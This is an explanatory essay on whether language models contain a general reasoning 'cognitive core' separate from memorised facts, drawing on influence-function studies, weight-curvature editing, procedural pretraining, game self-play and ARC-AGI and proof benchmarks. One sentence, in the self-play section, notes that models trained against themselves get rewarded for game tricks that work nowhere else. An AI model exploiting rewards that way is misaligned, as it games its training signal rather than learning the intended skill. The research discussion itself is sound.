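Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving AI, thinks language models remember too much. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that pretraining does two unrelated things. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word of an enormous amount of text, and in the process the model picks up both a great many facts and ways of solving problems. Karpathy would like researchers to remove most of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", a model that contains the algorithms and strategies of problem-solving and little else.

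Karpathy suspects that the facts a model has memorized interfere with its reasoning. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes one of Karpathy's examples, a program called nanochat that he had structured unusually. Coding models kept misinterpreting it because they had memorized too well how people usually write such programs.

A model that knows few facts could still look up the ones it needs. Karpathy compares what is in a model's weights to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and the text in its prompt to working memory. Patel pointed out that one version of Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but its weights could hold only about 0.07 bits for each. As you would expect, a model answers questions about a book much better when someone gives it the chapter.

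The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, where he doubts that there is a single cognitive core. He thinks that a version of himself who was just as smart but knew far less would in practice be rather dumb, as young people can be.

A model might learn reasoning and recall from different documents, store them in different weights, or improve at one without improving at the other. Researchers have looked for all three kinds of separation. But even a model that had lost every fact might still contain thousands of unrelated procedures, so showing that intelligence is one general ability also requires evidence about how the remaining abilities are connected.

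### Which documents teach a model to reason

To find out whether a document taught a model to give a certain answer, researchers could remove the document, train the model again and see whether the answer became less likely. For millions of documents this would take millions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

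- θ is the list of the model's weights.
- L(x, θ) is the model's loss on the document, which is higher the worse the model predicts it. ∇L is how the loss changes as each weight changes.
- H describes how the average loss over all the training data curves. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's push on the weights into an estimate of how far they would move.
- f(θ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, and ∇f is how this changes as each weight changes.

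For example, a model with one weight might guess the same value for each of 100 numbers. Its loss is half the squared error, so training sets the weight to the numbers' average, which is 5. One of the numbers is 9. Its gradient is 5 − 9 = −4 and the curvature, H, is 1, so its influence on the weight is 4. Removing it should therefore lower the weight by about 4 ÷ 100 = 0.04, to 4.96. The average of the other 99 numbers is 491 ÷ 99 ≈ 4.96, as predicted. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

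In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. One factual question was how tall the world's tallest mountain is. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics problems, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

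For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents included one with the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%, and the influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one that explained how to find a slope, as a formula or in code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, while most factual questions depended on different documents.

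These results fit the learned-procedures view well and the core-ability view less well. Documents that influenced one kind of mathematics mostly did not have a similar influence on another kind, so the models seem to have learned separate procedures from separate documents. However, if a model learned a general ability a little at a time from all its training documents, no document would stand out, and this method would probably miss the ability. Computer code may also have wider effects. The question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied about ten times as many of the most influential documents for reasoning as expected by chance, and Ruis and colleagues leave open whether code teaches something that helps with many tasks.

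Ruis and colleagues tested whether the slope questions share influential documents merely because they are worded alike. They repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. They studied only a sample of the training data, so the answers to the reasoning questions could be in the rest of it. But the sample did contain answers to many of the individual steps, and those documents had little influence.

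Influence functions may not reliably find the right documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one on a full collection of texts and the other on the same collection without the sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned the fact or pattern, it must have learned it from those sentences, and influence functions ought to identify them. Three versions of the method picked out sentences that were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. The paper also cites earlier work in which keyword search was better than one of these versions at finding documents that state a fact. The figures of 55% and 30% may therefore be too low, which would make the contrast with reasoning larger.

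### Removing memories from the weights

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate memory from reasoning inside a model. The method uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a certain direction. Moving the weights slightly in the wrong direction can make a model lose a passage it knows word for word, but different passages depend on different directions. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage and 0 for 999 others averages only 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 2 for all 1,000 passages averages 2. Directions that matter for only a few passages therefore look flat when averaged over a lot of text, while those that matter for nearly all passages stay curved.

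Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through a language model. For each table of weights W they chose, they measured what came in and how the output affected the loss, and used this to write the table as a sum:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, summed over every pair of i and j

- vⱼ is a pattern in the input, and μⱼ measures how strong that pattern tends to be.
- uᵢ is a pattern in the output, and λᵢ measures how strongly the loss responds to it.
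- Cᵢⱼ is how strongly the table turns input pattern j into output pattern i.
- λᵢ × μⱼ is the estimated curvature of that component.

The researchers edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public. They kept the most curved components, which together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
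| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edited model could still find an answer in a text but was worse at recalling one from memory, which is roughly what Karpathy wants. Its trouble with arithmetic is harder to reconcile with his view. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both models correctly calculated 80 and 160 and wrote 20 + 80 + 160, but the original answered 260 and the edited one answered 220.

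Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its sums, or that exact calculation may need weights that are used for little else. Ruis and colleagues, who studied different models, found that documents containing the answers had little influence on arithmetic, which favours the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a procedure can be as easy to damage as a fact.

Common facts also survived much better than rare ones. The model named countries' largest cities about as accurately as before, but its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. The edit therefore seems to separate what the model uses often from what it uses rarely, rather than procedures from facts. Logical reasoning may have survived because so much ordinary text requires it.

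Some of the scores that did not fall after the edit are also not very informative, because they were close to chance. On a task that requires tracking seven objects as people swap them, where guessing would score about 14%, the model scored 15.2% before the edit and 16.8% after it. Its results on logical expressions such as "not True and False" are more informative, because its score rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

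Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found a similar separation in networks that classify images. They trained a network to memorise 500 images of random noise, each with an arbitrary label. When they kept only about 45 of the most curved directions in the first layer, the network still classified real images almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. They found no such separation in the last layer. The method also worked less well when they measured curvature on data that included the examples they wanted the network to forget.

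They also found some support for Karpathy's suspicion that memory interferes with reasoning. They trained small models of the kind used for language to work out a mathematical rule from a few examples. The models at first got better at new rules, then got worse as they memorised the ones in their training data. Deleting the flat directions from part of one layer made the models worse at the memorised rules but better at new ones, and recovered about half of the ability they had lost. However, these memories were no use for new problems, whereas many facts are useful. For example, forgetting which drugs interact would not help a doctor reason about her patients.

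Other researchers have studied a model's activity while it answers a question, rather than its weights. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes a claim by Hong and colleagues that one direction in this activity controls the balance between reasoning and memory. It accepts that a single direction can distinguish questions that need reasoning from factual ones, but asks whether that direction stays the same after further training. Even if it does, the direction may activate many separate learned procedures rather than one general ability.

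Models also use reasoning to remember. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that when a model thinks before answering a factual question, it usually lists related facts, which make the right one easier to recall, and rarely deduces the answer. This resembles Anderson's account of human memory. A reasoning core without facts could not aid recall this way because it would have no related facts to list.

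### Training without facts

Researchers have also tried teaching a model procedures before it learns any facts. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on sequences generated by simple programs, such as balanced brackets or lists of random symbols for the model to sort, and then trained them in the usual way.

Even a very small amount of this training helped. A model trained on 0.3% as many abstract tokens as ordinary ones predicted English text better than a model with no abstract training. It also matched that model with only 55% of the English text. The corresponding figures were 67% for computer code and 86% for mathematics. In tests on smaller models, shuffling the abstract sequences removed the benefit, so the models must have learned something from the structure of the sequences.

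These gains might suggest that the abstract exercises strengthen a general ability to reason. The table shows the percentage of correct answers small models gave when they moved directly from the exercises to four simple tasks. One exercise was to copy a list without its repeats. The other was to predict how a fixed rule would change a row of ones and zeros.

| Earlier training | Finding an item in a list | Addition | Addition with digits reversed | Sorting |
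|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing repeats | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Ones and zeros | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Parts of both models combined | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

Each exercise helped with some tasks and made the model worse at others. Jiang and colleagues got the best all-round model by combining parts of the two trained models. They took the attention layers, which move information between different parts of a text, from the model trained to remove repeats, and the other main layers from the model trained on ones and zeros. This looks more like combining separate learned procedures than strengthening one general ability.

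A later study, *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026), trained models to keep track of a stack, which works like a pile of plates. Adding A and B, removing one item and then adding C leaves A and C, because B was on top. In a queue, the oldest item is removed first, so the same steps leave B and C.

Training on the stack improved the models' later answers to multi-step questions, by up to 3.9 points out of 100 on one benchmark. It helped with questions such as "Where was the director of this film born?", where the model must find the director before the birthplace. It did not consistently help with questions such as "Which of these two films is older?", where the model looks up two separate facts and compares them. Training on a queue produced worse results than no abstract training. If the stack had taught the models to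 reason in general, the queue should probably have done so too.

Doing the stack exercises before ordinary training helped much more than mixing them in, and doing them afterwards did not help at all. The models seem to have used the early procedure to learn other things, as a child who can count learns addition more easily. But the models in this study had at most 360 million weights, and those in the study by Jiang and colleagues had at most 1.3 billion. Larger models might learn something more general from the same exercises.

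### From games to mathematics

People who take chess lessons don't seem to become noticeably better at other things, but language models that practise games do. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models by having them play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. The training used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The models improved on several tests of reasoning, including mathematics, without practising any mathematics problems. They improved more than models trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

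This is the best evidence so far that models can carry reasoning over to a very different subject. The details suggest that they carry over particular habits. Checking each possible case was about as common in the models' mathematics (71%) as in their games (72%). Calculating the average payoff of a choice was much less common in mathematics (28%) than in games (78%), probably because few mathematics problems involve payoffs. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected this, since the two activities share the first habit much more often than the second.

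The transfer is also not automatic. *Stratagem* (2026) points out that when a model practices against itself, it is ordinarily rewarded for whatever wins the game, including tricks that work nowhere else. Its method gives extra credit for reasoning that could be useful outside the game, and its models improved at mathematics, general reasoning and programming. However, the models had been trained on a great deal of mathematics before they played any games, so the games may have increased how often they used methods they had already learned, rather than adding new ones.

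Training models on mathematics has had mixed effects on their performance in other subjects. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models that had received extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not gained much elsewhere. They then trained one model only on mathematics problems, using two methods. Reinforcement learning improved its performance in other subjects too, while imitating worked solutions often made it worse at them. The training method may therefore matter as much as the subject. One possible explanation is that only reinforcement learning improves a core ability. Another is that it does less damage to the other procedures the model already has.

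### Learning as the collection of skills

A model could improve steadily at everything without having a core of general reasoning ability. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues propose that networks learn many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. How often each quantum is useful follows a power law, so a few are useful all the time and most very rarely.

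Suppose that each prediction requires exactly one skill, and that the frequency with which skill number k comes up is proportional to 1/k². The second most common skill then comes up a quarter as often as the most common one, and the tenth comes up a hundredth as often. The share of predictions for which a model lacks the right skill is:

| Skills the model has learned | Predictions that need a skill it lacks |
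|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

Each time the number of skills rises tenfold, failures fall to about a tenth of their previous level. Every skill is separate and the model learns each one abruptly, but on a graph the result looks like smooth progress in one ability. A larger model would have all the skills of a smaller one plus others, so a general factor would appear across models even without a core ability, as it does in Thomson's theory.

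The theory fits some of the evidence. Michaud and colleagues found that smooth average progress in language models can hide sudden progress on particular predictions, and they developed a way to identify many separate skills in a small model. But they admit that gradual progress is more typical of large language models, and that a single smooth process might be a simpler explanation for it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory accurately predicts how performance improves with a network's size but usually underestimates how fast it improves during training. The paper proposes a rival "Domino" model that better fits published results on training speed, though that model also rests on the assumption that knowledge comes in separate pieces.

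The pieces may also depend on each other. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later work by Michaud and colleagues in which broad training gave a network the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If nearly all other skills build on a small set of early ones, that set would be fairly close to a core ability, even if the network had learned each of them separately.

Researchers can also store procedures outside the model. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) extracts procedures from records of solved problems and lets a model look them up while it reasons. This improved models' results in mathematics, science and programming, and a larger store of procedures helped more. If a model can look up both facts and procedures, Karpathy's core would need to contain even less than he proposes. The core would still have to recognise which procedure suits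 a problem and adapt it, which is what believers in a core ability care about most.

None of these experiments isolates that part. Merullo and colleagues kept the weights that the model uses most widely, but these must also support grammar and could support many common procedures. To find a core ability, researchers would have to look for a small set of weights whose removal makes a model worse at logic, planning and mathematics but leaves its grammar and memory for facts intact.

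## Whether machines can solve problems unlike those they were trained on

Ruthenis found it very hard to think of a problem for which a language model had no template. If a model has been trained on hundreds of similar problems, a good score proves little about its general ability, so some researchers have tried to write problems that nobody could have practised. François Chollet created the best-known ones.

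### Skill and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because a system can reach almost any level of skill with enough practice or enough built-in knowledge. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

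Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and its experience. His formula, slightly condensed, is:

I = average over all tasks of [w × Σ p × G ÷ (P + E)], summed over every course of training that produces the required skill

- w is the weight of the task, which depends on how valuable it is and how much skill it requires.
- p is the probability of a particular course of training.
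- G is how hard it is to generalise from the training to the task. It is 0 if the best solution to the training examples already solves the whole task, and close to 1 if that solution hardly helps.
- P is the system's prior knowledge, as a share of the information needed to solve the task.
- E is the relevant information that the system receives during training, on the same scale. If the system fails to retain something and has to see it again, it counts again.

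Suppose two programs learn to play a card game equally well, each through a single course of training. The weight is 1, G is 0.6, and both programs start with a fifth of what they need, so P is 0.2. The first program needs 0.4 of experience and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. The second forgets most of what it sees, so it needs 2.8 of experience and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2. By this formula, the first program is five times as intelligent as the second, even though they play equally well.

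Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does. The result also depends on where prior knowledge (P) ends and experience (E) begins. P can't exceed 1, since no system can start with more than the whole solution, but E has no upper limit. Counting a language model's pretraining as prior knowledge therefore adds at most 1 to the denominator, while counting it as experience could add far more and make the same model look much less intelligent.

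### Puzzles without words

Chollet published his definition of intelligence with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), designed to hold knowledge constant. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, each first grid contains several blue shapes, and the second grid is the same except that the largest shape is red.

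Chollet intended the ARC puzzles to require only "core knowledge" that young children already have. This includes knowing that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals, counting small numbers, and simple geometry such as symmetry. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, and the organisers keep some puzzles back for testing, so memorising the published answers does not help. The organisers also tried the second version, ARC-AGI-2, on members of the public. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people could solve all of its puzzles without prior training.

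ARC puzzles still require core knowledge, much of it visual. To find the largest blue shape, a solver has to treat touching cells as one object, ignore the background and compare areas. People have practised this with their eyes since infancy, while language models usually receive the grids as rows of numbers. The Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores across generations, is another reason to doubt that the puzzles measure ability independent of learning, since it was especially large on Raven's matrices, which look a lot like ARC puzzles.

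Comparing two programs helps show how useful the right built-in knowledge is. In May 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3, trained on an enormous amount of text, scored only 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that turn a puzzle's input grid into its output grid, guided by hand-written routines for spotting core-knowledge patterns. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor for each.

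The other program, CompressARC, uses no pretraining or outside data. For each puzzle, it trains a small network from scratch to find the most compact description of that puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run these tests, reports that CompressARC scored about 4%. CompressARC and o3 have similar scores and very unequal experience, though they were probably tested on different sets of puzzles. If o3's pretraining counts as experience, CompressARC is far more intelligent than o3 by Chollet's definition, at least on these puzzles. But CompressARC can do nothing else, and its designers built some knowledge of grids into the structure of the network.

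### From 3% to nearly 100%

The scores soon rose. The table shows some of the main results in order. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead of static puzzles.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | – | 62.7% |
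| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | – | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize (2025) attributed much of that year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and tries to improve it. ARC puzzles suit this method well because a solver can check a proposed rule against the puzzle's example pairs. Many problems outside ARC offer no such check. A doctor, for example, has no solved examples of the same patient's case to test a diagnosis against.

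GPT-5.6 Sol was close to perfect on the puzzles but could hardly play the games, which is harder to explain if both depend on a single ability. Two models from the autumn show the same pattern. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. These models may have learned procedures for coloured grids that were little use in the games. Or the games may depend on something the puzzles don't test, such as remembering what happened a hundred moves ago.

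### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, so a program that eventually wins by pressing every button gets little credit.

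People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer actions on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could win the games.

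Actions are a good measure of experience within the game, so this is close to what Chollet's definition requires. But they don't measure experience from before the game. The human testers had a lifetime of seeing and handling things, and may have played video games for years. Astra had read more than any person could and may have practised on many similar games. The comparison shows that Astra now learns a new game quickly, but not how much training it took to reach that point.

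Astra's notes from the games suggest how it does this. It wrote down objects, positions and rules in a shorthand it invented, which looks rather like computer code. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a mechanism. When the testers let it run programs, it wrote new tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

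Someone who believes in a core ability can point out that no one taught Astra that notation, and that it built a working model of each game from a few observations. But language models also get a lot of practice at turning unfamiliar systems into code, and that skill could be a single learned procedure, like long division but much broader. If so, people and machines need general methods, as Wentworth argued, and can learn them, as Anderson argued.

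### Where the missing 37 points were

Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models on equal terms, and 99.9% in OpenAI's version. The gap comes from how much information the model retained. In the standard set-up, Astra kept only the notes it wrote down. OpenAI's version kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the history when it became too long.

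OpenAI had noticed the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard set-up threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so it had to work the game out again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the set-up dropped the oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

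TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with these memory features Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard set-up with the setting at maximum. It also warns against the comparison many news reports made between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got that score in the standard set-up.

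According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers object that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts and not on general intelligence. This objection seems unfair to the ARC-AGI-3 result. Astra's memory features contain no information about the games, and OpenAI uses the same ones in its ordinary products. Astra works out the rules itself, and the memory features let it keep what it has worked out. A person who forgot their thoughts after every move would also play badly, but few people would conclude that this person was unable to reason.

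Other set-ups give the model part of the solution. In April 2026 ARC Prize put as much human understanding of the games as it could into the software around a model. This system scored 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, while models on their own scored under 1%. Most of the ability behind that score presumably came from the people who built the system.

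A model can also use techniques that another model has worked out. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, a software company's own test, reports that a small Gemini model scored 37.33 by itself and 96.42 after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. Like Amundsen in the Arctic, the small model could use techniques that it would have struggled to discover. Most of the difficulty in these games therefore seems to be in finding the rules rather than following them.

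The memory features don't settle whether Astra has one general ability or many procedures, because a model that kept losing track of its progress could make little use of either. But they show that a low score can be due more to the set-up than to the model. The new scores of 97% and above, which models from Google and Anthropic have also reached, should probably be compared with Astra's 99.9%, not its 62.7%.

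### Unsolved mathematics

ARC games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize says that solving them all doesn't prove a system is AGI. Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because the training data can't contain a known solution. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, some very deep and some that may have attracted little attention.

Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of Astra on 68 open Erdős problems with a fixed budget, and the model solved two. That is about 3%, though with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 10%. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem from the 1970s about networks of points and lines. Such announcements show what a model can do at its best, but they leave out the failures. Epoch AI chose its problems before it knew which ones the model would solve,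 so its result is a better guide to how often a model succeeds.

Professional mathematicians had also failed at these problems, so Astra's sixty-six failures don't show that it lacks general intelligence or only repeats what it has learned. Its two successes may not have required inventing new methods. A problem may be open only because nobody has tried the right combination of known techniques, and a model that knows many techniques will sometimes find that combination. Mathematicians would have to read the proofs to see how much in them is new.

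Models also do worse on scientific research tasks when they have to find their own method. ASI-Bench contains 60 such tasks in 11 fields, with varying amounts of guidance. According to figures that the company Unizen AI quotes from the benchmark's paper, the best score was 72.29 out of 100 when the instructions included the full method and 51.60 when they gave only the objective and the data. We would expect a drop like this if models mainly carry out learned procedures. But people also do better when told how to do a task, and without human scores we can't say whether a 21-point drop is unusually large.

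### Familiar problems with a change

Researchers can also slightly change a problem that models solve easily. Someone who understands the problem should find the new version about as easy, but someone who has memorised a procedure may apply it where it no longer fits, like the expert bridge players who had trouble with new bidding rules.

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models on school mathematics problems with irrelevant details added. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. They had probably seen many problems in which a number after "but" had to be subtracted.

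Those models are now long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about Astra. Altered problems also stop being a good test once they are famous, and the kiwi problem has appeared in so many articles since then that a current model may have memorized the trick.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) try to remove familiar content altogether. In their test, ProofGrid, models write, check and repair proofs about meaningless letters, in a notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt. For example, a model may conclude "q" from "if p then q" and "p". A computer checks every step, so a model can't get credit for a lucky answer.

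Models with similar scores on ordinary mathematics problems performed very differently on this. The table compares three such models from 2025 on a standard set of competition problems and on ProofGrid's simplest proof-writing task.

| Model | Competition problems | Writing simple proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

OpenAI's o4-mini is a more extreme case. It scored 99.5% on a difficult American mathematics exam, but only 6% on one of the harder proof-writing tasks, where o3 scored 22%. Much of its success on the exam may therefore have come from knowing how to do exam problems.

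The newest models in the study do well on several of the basic tasks, though none has solved the hardest ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that even top models write proofs with faulty steps that they reject when shown those steps alone. The models evidently have a procedure for checking a step but don't reliably use it while writing. This fits poorly with the idea that one ability is at work everywhere, but people also overlook mistakes in their own writing.

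An abstract problem can still be familiar, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou claim too much when they say their problems require fluid intelligence because they are entirely abstract. Logic textbooks are full of proofs about p and q, and a model trained on a few hundred such proofs has had plenty of chances to learn the standard moves.

### General learning or more practice?

The ARC results may mean that the models have become better at learning itself. Astra learned hidden games it had not seen before, using fewer actions than most people, and built new tools as it needed them. Another explanation is that developers have trained their models on more kinds of problem, so fewer problems are unfamiliar to them. The public games show what an ARC-AGI-3 game is like, and a company could produce thousands of similar ones for its models to practise on. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from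 memorising them, but it could still become an expert in games of that kind.

Scores would rise under either reading, so rising scores alone can't show which is right. Models that had done very well on ARC-AGI-2 scored low on ARC-AGI-3, which supports the second reading, though some would have scored higher if they had been able to retain their reasoning. Astra's efficiency supports the first reading, unless it had practised a lot on similar games.

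One way to find out is to measure how well a model performs relative to how much it has practised the task. A company could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one practises on ARC-like games, and then compare them on the hidden games. If the copy without practice does nearly as well, it is learning the games as it plays. If it scores 5% and the practised copy scores 95%, most of the practised copy's ability came from practice. Only the companies can run this experiment on their largest models, but they could at least publish how many ARC-like games their models trained on.

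Researchers could also run the ten-skill learning experiment on models, counting how many practice examples a model needs to reach the same standard on each of ten unrelated tasks. A general learner should need few examples for any of them, while a model that relies on having trained on similar tasks might need thousands for each. If the number fell steadily from one task to the next, the model would be getting better at learning, unless it was picking up procedures that the researchers didn't realise the tasks shared.

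An easier test will be possible whenever someone releases a new benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's weights are fixed, so it can't train on a test released later. Researchers could give it the new test on the first day, with its memory features on, alongside people who have never seen that kind of task either. If Astra does about as well as the people and needs no more attempts, wider coverage will be a much less convincing explanation. If Astra's score falls back to 1%, and its successors improve only after training on similar tasks, general learning will be a much less convincing explanation.
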